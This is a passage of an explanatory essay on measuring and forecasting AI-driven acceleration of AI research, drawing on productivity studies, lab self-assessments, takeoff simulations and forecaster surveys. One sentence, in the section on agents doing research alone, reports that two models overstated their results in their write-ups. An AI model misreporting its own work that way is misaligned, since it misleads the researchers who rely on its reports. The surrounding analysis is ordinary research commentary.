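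Adding AI researchers could also bring less variety than adding people, because copies of one model have the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did. But identical copies can share code and results without years of training, so they may be much easier to coordinate than a human team of the same size. Trammell expects models to become more varied as developers learn to train them differently.

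### An experiment that could decide it

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the algorithms. If groups with a tenth of the compute do nearly as well, compute is a weak bottleneck. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, which bears directly on the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two versions. But a test at frontier scale costs as much as a frontier training run, so only a few companies could run one.

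The amount of labour also has to vary widely. With equal weights and ten times the labour, the function gives a pace of 2.8 for σ = 0.83 and 3.2 for σ = 1, a difference that would be hard to detect in a noisy experiment. With a hundred times the labour, the figures are 6 and 10. A developer could run a hundred times as many agents for an experiment, though nobody could hire a hundred times as many people. Trammell suggests a similar experiment, in which increasingly large groups of agents work for a fixed period on making NanoGPT train more efficiently. That would also show when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. To separate this duplication from a shortage of compute, the experimenters would have to vary the agents' compute budget independently.

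As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published such an experiment. In September, Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, called the evidence on compute mixed and said that settling the question would take more data. A month later, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presented a new model of automated research but left a full account of compute's roles to future work. METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic, but that does not show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing.

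Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring developers to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Those figures would replace the guesses about the weights, but only experiments that change the mix of labour and compute can show how well one substitutes for the other.

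## Measuring whether AI research has sped up

The strength of the feedback loop depends on how much AI helps with research now, and the calibrations so far rely largely on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. Researchers have also timed programmers, measured code output, tracked one company's benchmark scores and had AI agents do research on their own. The results range from a 20% slowdown to a 52-fold speed-up. Much of this range arises because one study measures how long a task takes, another how much a researcher gets done, and another how fast a company's models improve.

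### Timing people at work

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. The tasks took about 20% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

This result is now out of date as a measure of speed. The models dated from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kwa thinks the developers' inexperience with AI was partly responsible for the slowdown. The gap between the developers' actual and perceived speed matters more today, because surveys rely on the same kind of judgement. The developers worked at about 0.83 times their normal speed but thought they were working at 1.2 times, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4.

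By 2026, Kwa writes, developers' preference for working with AI had become too strong for METR to run another randomised trial. Such a trial needs people who will do half their tasks without AI, and those who gain most from AI have the most reason to decline. Participants may also hold back the tasks on which AI would help most. Either effect would make the measured speed-up too small.

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. In its survey, technical workers put the increase in the value of their work at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's *Notes* describe a study by Amy Deng that used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code to estimate an upper limit on the productivity gain. Transcripts can't easily provide more than an upper limit, because people give AI the tasks it is good at, including some they would never have done by hand.

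A case at Anthropic shows how large this bias can be. In April 2026 Claude produced more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic counts this among the work that would not have happened without AI, so the fixes, though useful, did not save four years of an engineer's time.

### What Anthropic measured inside the company

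Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives the fullest set of figures from inside an AI developer. The amount of code merged per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa calculated that writing eight times as much code would multiply researchers' output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8, even if AI helps only with coding. The calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that their output is the geometric mean of the code they write and everything else they do.

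This figure barely depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will shift their time from coding to other work once AI makes coding quick. To produce eight times the code in the little time they still spend on it, they must be coding about 23 times as fast, and the uplift is about 2.8. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time coding, so a coding speed-up of about five is enough to explain the eightfold output, and the uplift is about 2.9.

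The calculation is more sensitive to the value of a line of code. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines per finished task when they could use AI, roughly 1.83 times as many by the central estimate. If AI-written code at Anthropic is padded to the same extent, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa combines this adjustment with a model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code, and gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. His own central guess is about 2.5.

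The fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's newest model, as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude cases like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expects that the true increase was somewhat smaller. If its staff overestimated by the same factor as the developers in METR's trial, the true figure would be 2.8, though nobody knows whether they did.

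There are other reasons to distrust such polls. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the median staff estimate in February, with Claude Opus 4.6, was a twofold gain. Todd takes the rise from two to four as a sign of rapid progress but doubts the absolute numbers, citing an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that the true uplift was about 1.6.

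Anthropic also gives every new model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These speed-ups depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training. The comparison between the two models is still sound, because both had the same task and starting code.

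Another study gave agents more freedom by letting them design all the experiments themselves. They had to find out how well a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score runs from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers scored 23% in about a week, while a team of Claude agents scored 97%.

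The agents worked a combined 800 hours, while two people work perhaps 80 in a normal week, so the comparison does not show that an agent is four times as good as a researcher. But agents can work in parallel, and they are cheap. The computing cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per hour of agent work. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

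Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

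Because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the researcher was easier to beat than usual. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's decisions were split evenly between the two types, a model that won 64% of the time on the weak choices and 20% on the strong ones would win 42% of the time overall, which would make it useful as an adviser but not yet ready to be put in charge.

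### Converting faster tasks into faster progress

If AI speeds up a share p of a job by a factor of m, and the mix of work stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − p) + p/m).

If half the work becomes four times faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of the original time, so it is 1.6 times faster. Even a 52-fold speed-up of half the work would make the whole job less than twice as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, and it applies at Anthropic, where engineers now produce code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck.

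The formula assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but the code figures show that the mix has changed. If coding used to take half the time, and each project still needed the same proportions of code and other work, even instant coding could only have doubled the output of code. An eightfold rise means researchers are using more code per project, writing code that matters less, or both. When they can adjust the mix in useful ways, as in Kwa's model, making half the work four times faster doubles their output instead of raising it 1.6-fold.

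Getting from a researcher's output to the pace at which models improve also means allowing for experimental compute and for growth in training compute, as Cotra does. Suppose that labour and experimental compute count equally towards algorithmic progress, and that half of the normal improvement in models comes from algorithms and half from growth in training compute. If labour is multiplied by L while both kinds of compute keep to their old trends, the pace of improvement is multiplied by

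½ + ½√L.

| Estimate of what AI does for researchers | Labour uplift | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of model improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the work becomes four times faster, fixed mix | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Kwa's calculation from the amount of code | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's poll, taken at face value | 4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Cotra's estimate for late 2026 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.1 |

The exact shares are guesses, and the calculation leaves out that easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. But it shows why a large uplift for individuals can be hard to see in a company's results. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI had fallen well short of doubling the pace of its progress. This is consistent with a poll in which staff reported a fourfold uplift, because an uplift of that size would have made its models improve only about 1.5 times as fast.

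### The pace at which Anthropic's models improve

Benchmark scores avoid this chain of conversions because they measure the models directly. METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 relied on these scores for its main public estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

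AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only one method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth and count against a doubling. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would not count against a doubling.

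The estimate also depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump from Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Those scores also come from an index increasingly made up of benchmarks on which models are close to the maximum score.

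Even if the doubling is real, AI may not have caused it. Benchmark progress had sped up by about as much once before, when AI was doing very little research. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and the arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps. METR's baseline starts at about that point, so the new doubling is in addition to the earlier speedup.

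An unusually large training run could also have produced a jump. Todd suspected this had happened with Mythos Preview, which cost about five times as much to use as earlier models and was therefore probably much bigger. METR had better data, and Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Human ideas are harder to rule out, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as crediting the jump at Mythos Preview to human research.

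METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is compatible with Anthropic's statement, because METR was referring to the acceleration under way in October 2026. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, so the 80% does not apply to everything gained over the year. Any such figure depends on judgement about what would have happened without AI, because there is no identical company that did the same work without it.

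Readers can't check that judgement because Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which it said could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers remained very uncertain how to put it together. One member of the team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

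Anthropic's assessments moved towards METR's during the year. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident of this because models were approaching the maximum score on its most concrete tests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that a private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

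A twofold speedup matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra describes the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July. An estimate with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the company has reached a twofold speedup.

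### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt (2026), *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

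This is a company's account of itself, based on its own index, and no outside team had METR's kind of access. A steady index also doesn't prove that AI made no difference. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress on its old trend. Google DeepMind would then see no acceleration, even though its progress would slow without AI.

A few weeks later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression. The News International reported that, in an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have meant the kind of help that leaves the trend unchanged, or things may have changed since October. He gave no measurement, so his remark is weaker evidence than the index.

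### Leaving agents to do research alone

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether AI could already do research without people. It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run experiments costing thousands of dollars. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups.

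Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether they could have invented it. Any test built on a published discovery has this problem once the discovery enters new models' training data.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) avoided this problem by using two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, and the researchers knew their own solutions, which might have made them stricter judges. But the outcome fits Anthropic's account of its own models as very good at carrying out experiments and much weaker at deciding what to work on and when to give up.

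The agents behind the 97% result also designed their own experiments and, like the models in Epoch AI's test, had a score to optimise, so automatic feedback can't fully explain the difference between the results. The tests also set very different standards. Anthropic compared its agents with two people who had worked for about a week, whereas Epoch AI compared its models with a method that researchers had thought worth publishing. Published methods are the successes from many attempts, so matching one is much harder than matching an ordinary week's work.

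### METR's time horizons

To find a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a range of tasks. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. According to Anthropic's report, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons now double about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks. In an older trend, horizons doubled every seven months, so progress by this measure is now nearly twice as fast. The estimate covers public models from all developers and does not depend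 on Anthropic's internal data.

METR's time horizons support the claim that progress has accelerated, but they don't show what caused it. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in time horizons to October 2024, when AI was not yet doing much research. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted straight lines, broken lines and several kinds of curve to four measures of capability, and found acceleration in three. Most of the acceleration was on tasks whose answers are easy to check, where reinforcement learning works best.

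A 27-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a researcher can hand over 27-hour jobs, because success half the time is too unreliable for most work. The horizon is much shorter when higher reliability is required. Todd notes that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 14 hours with 50% reliability, but only tasks of about one hour with 80%. Work that passes a test may still be unusable. In March 2026, METR reported that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests.

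Time horizons are becoming harder to measure because METR needs tasks longer than the horizon and people to complete them. When METR tested Mythos Preview, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours and near the limit of what its tasks could measure. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow tenfold in another year, and a person would need nearly seven working weeks to complete each task at the new horizon.

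### Which findings can be reconciled

The slowdown in METR's trial does not conflict with the later speed-ups, because AI agents that could write and run whole programs hardly existed at the time, and Anthropic's code output didn't begin to climb until 2025. Epoch AI's and Kirgis's results are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, because agents that fail at research on their own can still speed it up greatly if people choose the questions and AI does the engineering. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this might come soon.

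The estimates of labour uplift look harder to reconcile, since Greenblatt's is 1.6 and Cotra's is 10. They differ partly because Greenblatt's estimate is for the spring, and the uplift that Anthropic staff reported rose from about 4 in March to about 12 in November. The methods also differ, since Greenblatt estimated how much AI helps researchers, while Cotra calculated the uplift needed to explain the doubled pace of improvement.

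Cotra's method magnifies any error in the starting figure. If P is the pace of improvement due to AI, the conversion used for the table gives a labour uplift of (2P − 1)². Suppose AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. METR's main estimate of 1.9 then gives a P of 1.72 and an uplift of about 6. Its estimate of 1.4, which uses all developers' models, gives an uplift of 2.7, almost exactly what Kwa got from the code figures. METR's whole range of 1.1 to 2.9 gives uplifts from 1.3 to 16. Every survey and calculation of uplift at Anthropic falls within that range, so METR's assessment can't show which is right.

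The conflict between Anthropic and Google DeepMind is harder to resolve. An uplift of 1.6 would make models improve only about 1.1 times as fast, a change that could easily be lost in the noise of a capability index. Google DeepMind could therefore be getting real help from AI and still see no significant speed-up. But if its researchers had close to a tenfold uplift, the lack of a speed-up would be very hard to explain, unless ideas had suddenly become much harder to find or its compute growth had slowed.

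Both companies say that AI writes most of their code, so it would be surprising if AI sped up labour tenfold at one and hardly at all at the other. Anthropic may have gone much further in letting agents run experiments as well as write code. Or 1.4 may be a more accurate figure for Anthropic than 1.9, in which case the two companies do not differ much. Anthropic's redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would help decide between these explanations, especially if Google DeepMind published its own.

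## Turning the estimates into a forecast of speed

A return to research above 1 implies that progress would keep speeding up once AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips. A forecast of speed also needs a starting pace and an estimate of how far software can improve. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, combines all three in a simulation.

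The simulation starts when a company replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems that are as capable as the researcher and think 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold. The company gets no additional chips, and nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks.

### Choosing the inputs

The first input is how much faster software progress becomes when this workforce arrives. When asked directly, five AI researchers gave answers implying about a tenfold speed-up. When they estimated the sources of the gain separately, their answers implied 28-fold. A simple growth equation gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

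For the return to research, they use a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They started from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and raised it to 4 because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, and post-training adds further gains. They then cut it to 1.2 to allow for fixed computing power and for ideas getting harder to find. Depending on which of these adjustments a forecaster accepts, the return could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 4.

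The last input is how much room software has left to improve. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10²⁸ calculations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. If so, software could become 10,000 times more efficient just by matching human learning. Allowing for uncertainty, they put this gap at two to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

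Davidson and Houlden then list ways to learn more efficiently than people do. The brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, far less than the ideal amount for a language model of that size. Fixing this might improve efficiency by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Better teaching material might add another factor of 3 to 300, and there are smaller gains from studying only relevant subjects, improving the learning algorithm and letting AIs share their internal states. Together, these gains come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but they lower the top figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. The total room for improvement is then 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, since effective training compute has been growing about tenfold a year.

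This is the least well supported input, as they acknowledge. The 22,000-fold gain in pretraining efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues examined is only a little over four orders of magnitude, and it took eleven years, during which computing power also grew enormously.

### Running the simulation

The simulation counts doublings of software, where a doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. At the recent pace this takes three months. After automation, each doubling time follows from the one before:

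next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)).

Here r is the return to research, and p measures how much extra labour helps. With p at its median of 0.3, twice the labour makes progress 1.23 times as fast. After every doubling, r falls by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling.

With all inputs at their medians, the first doubling takes 11 days. Doublings get slightly faster until about the fifteenth, when r drops below 1, and then they slow down. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently supplied half of AI progress and growing compute the other half, so a year of ordinary progress is equivalent to eight doublings. The roughly 35 doublings in the first year after automation therefore amount to about 4.4 years of ordinary progress.

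They ran the simulation many times with inputs drawn at random from the ranges. In 57% of runs, at least three years of progress fitted into one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. The same amounts of progress fitted into four months in 41% and 12% of runs, respectively. They advise readers to take at most one significant figure seriously, so their headline estimates for the one-year case are about 60% and 20%.

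Davidson and Houlden don't rank the inputs by importance, but their equations make it easy to change one at a time and leave the others at their medians.

| Input | Range | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software | 2 to 32 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Return to research | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.0 to 11 |
| Years of progress left before the ceiling | 6 to 16 | 3.4 to 5.2 |

The return to research matters most. At the median return, the ceiling has little effect because progress slows long before reaching it. But at a return of 3.6, software reaches the ceiling, or gets very near it, within the first year, so that year contains about 6 or 16 years of progress, depending on where the ceiling is. Ten years of progress in one year therefore requires both a high return and a distant ceiling.

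The results hardly change if the developer has to retrain its models. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32% in a version where AI takes over research gradually. That version starts earlier, with a higher median return of 1.7 and three more orders of magnitude of room for improvement.

### Common errors

A return above the threshold of 1 means only that progress would accelerate after full automation. With a return of 1.2, the first year could contain 1.1 or 6.5 years of progress, depending on the initial speed-up. The simulation also starts at full automation and doesn't predict when that will happen, so the threshold can't be read as a date.

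Ignoring the ceiling is just as serious a mistake. If the return stayed at 1.2 forever, the median run would reach infinite software efficiency after 11 months. If the return instead falls as software nears its limits, the median run makes 4.4 years of progress in one year and then slows down.

A forecast can also count hardware growth twice. Effective compute has grown tenfold a year, with better software and added computing power each contributing a factor of about 3.2. AI researchers working on software speed up only the software part. If they make it eight times faster, one year brings eight years of software progress, a gain of 10⁴, or about 10^4.5 if the developer also keeps adding chips at the old rate. Applying the speed-up to all growth in effective compute would wrongly predict a gain of 10⁸. A subtler form of the error is to add future compute growth to a forecast based on a return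 measured while compute was growing, since that return already partly reflects compute growth.

In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that there is room for about 13 orders of magnitude of progress from better software, about 6 from better chips, and about 5 from making more chips using energy captured on Earth. The total of 24 applies only if AI is also designing chips and building factories, so a forecast about software alone should not use it.

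### AI 2027 and its successors

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which a fictional company automates its own research and soon builds superintelligence. The forecast behind it, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without AI help and with a fixed supply of chips, then divides by the speed-up from AI. For example, people might need four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. AI would make the work 5 times as fast at the start and 25 times as fast by the end, so the step would take about four months. In the median forecast, getting from superhuman coder to superintelligence takes about a year.

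The median human-only times add up to 118 years. That is less than 118 years of progress at the recent pace, because a fixed group of people with fixed chips would slow down as they ran out of easy ideas. Davidson and Houlden roughly calculate that their simulation gives a 20% chance of an explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median. They give about the same chance to ten years of progress in one year, so AI 2027 forecasts progress at roughly that speed.

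Lifland later found an error in the part of the work that predicted when the superhuman coder would arrive. He explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the model assumed software would improve twice as fast as before if AI doubled researchers' speed. But the doubling is relative to how fast researchers would progress without AI at the same stage, when the remaining ideas are harder. Near the limits of software, even a millionfold speed-up would achieve very little.

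The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) corrected this and made other changes, which together moved the median date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. In the new model, any explosion depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. In the median case, taste improves too slowly to sustain acceleration by itself, and each doubling of the speed-up from AI takes 20% longer than the last, but in 38% of simulations the doublings get faster.

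With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of AI taking over all coding, and 43% within three years. After allowing for things the model omits, such as automated chip production, Lifland estimates 30% and 60%. These figures can't be converted exactly into years of progress, because superintelligence is defined here as a level of ability relative to people.

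Forecasts of the starting date are even less stable. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one input, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the date of full coding automation in the AI Futures Model from 2028 to 2049. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

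A later update from the AI Futures Project relies less on time horizons. Kokotajlo assumes that AI now makes coding twice as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up. The speed-up minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. The update also models the time needed to train each new AI, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. In July 2026, Kokotajlo told the 80,000 Hours podcast that his median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

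### A survey on speed and a forecast of automation

METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions, how likely AI progress was to triple in speed. Tripling meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

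This is much lower than Davidson and Houlden's 60%, but their figure assumes that full automation has already happened. METR's question has a deadline and requires the faster pace to last two years, although it also counts growth in chips, which makes the threshold easier to reach. When METR told the experts to suppose that a panel agreed AI could replace human researchers, they thought a tripling more likely than not, which is close to Davidson and Houlden's result. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. There were so few participants that one or two different answers could have changed the medians considerably.

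In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help, and a 30% chance for 2027. These are forecasts of automation rather than speed, because a model could build its successor alone and take just as long as people do. Clark also expects AI to advance more slowly if it has few original ideas. He told Axios, in *Intelligence explosion*, that the speed would if anything increase further, but gave no number.

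Clark's 60% and Davidson and Houlden's 57% together probably imply a less than 34% chance of automation by the end of 2028 followed by at least three years of progress in one year. Multiplying the two gives 34%, but this assumes that Clark's milestone is the same as Davidson and Houlden's starting point, which also includes a 900-fold rise in research labour.

| Forecast | What it assumes | Chance | Pace of progress |
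|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Full automation of AI research | about 60% | At least 3 years in one, from software alone |
| Forethought | The same | about 20% | At least 10 years in one, from software alone |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | A superhuman coder in March 2027 | 50% | Roughly 10 years in one |
| AI Futures Project, Lifland's judgement | Full automation of coding | 30% | Superintelligence within a year; no clean conversion |
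| METR, experts | Nothing | 20% | 6 years in two before 2029, including chips |
| METR, superforecasters | Nothing | 8% | The same |
| Clark | Nothing | 60% | None given; automation by the end of 2028 |

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects none of the fast outcomes. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published on Interconnects, he accepts that models are becoming central to building their successors. But an explosion requires each improvement to bring a bigger one and the loop to keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will prevent this and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight. He borrows Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", which holds that the more people learn about intelligence, the harder the next advance becomes.

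Lambert's first source of friction is that AI can automate only narrow research. Agents are good at improving a single score, but the best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. He also recalls that automated searches for better model designs caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed his job.

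The second friction is that each extra agent helps less than the last. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents, but few people can usefully direct 30 or 40, and hardly anyone could think of 300 tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to have the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Progress would then depend on the intuition of a few top researchers and on the time experiments take. The third friction, which he considers minor, is that people will still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

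In reply to the first point, Clark argues that most AI progress comes from scaling up a system, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI is already good at this kind of engineering. In one test, agents post-train small open models. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by human experts. Lambert could answer that the remaining half is the hard part, and Anthropic's account of Claude's weak judgement supports him. But the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, although only on tasks with checkable answers, which are the narrow kind Lambert has in mind.

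Lifland partly agrees with the second point. He said on AXRP that in his model even unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15-fold, but he argues that better research taste makes each experiment more valuable. In support, Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that about half of AI scaling since 2020 came from better algorithms, though computing power was growing at the same time, which weakens this evidence.

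Such gains would have to be very large to produce the most extreme speeds. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* breaks a 2,500-fold speed-up into four gains, any one of which would be a remarkable achievement: choosing experiments 10 times better, learning 5 times more from each, avoiding bugs that waste half of them, and using 25 times less computing power per experiment.

Diminishing returns rule out acceleration only if they are steep enough, and Lambert gives no figure for how steep they are. But his view still fits within Davidson and Houlden's ranges. With an initial speed-up of 2 and a return of 0.4, software would supply only about half a year's worth of progress in the first year. Chips growing at their old rate would supply the other half, so AI would keep improving at about its recent pace.

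### How much forecasters' records count

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, but models reached 94% by September.

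These results favour experts where they disagree with superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* finds that experts tend to predict more progress in those cases. But forecasts more bullish than the experts' are not necessarily accurate. The AI Futures Project calculates that actual progress has been about 70–90% as fast as AI 2027 predicted.

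Forecasters can also overcorrect. Early in 2026, a METR forecaster wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she no longer thought it likely that agents would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks by the end of the year. Clark reports that Cotra thought it reasonable to expect 100-hour tasks by then. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is much closer to 24 than to 100, though it comes from harder tasks.

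A good record of forecasting benchmarks and revenue is most useful for judging forecasts of when AI will automate coding, and much less useful for judging forecasts of what would follow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well on questions about 2025 as people who expected it later, so people with different long-run views can forecast the next year equally well. Todd's scorecard is a good reason to think the superforecasters' 8% in METR's survey is too low. It gives much less reason to change Davidson and Houlden's 20% for ten years of progress in one year, because nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of what happens after full automation.

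## Judging whether one developer could pull far ahead

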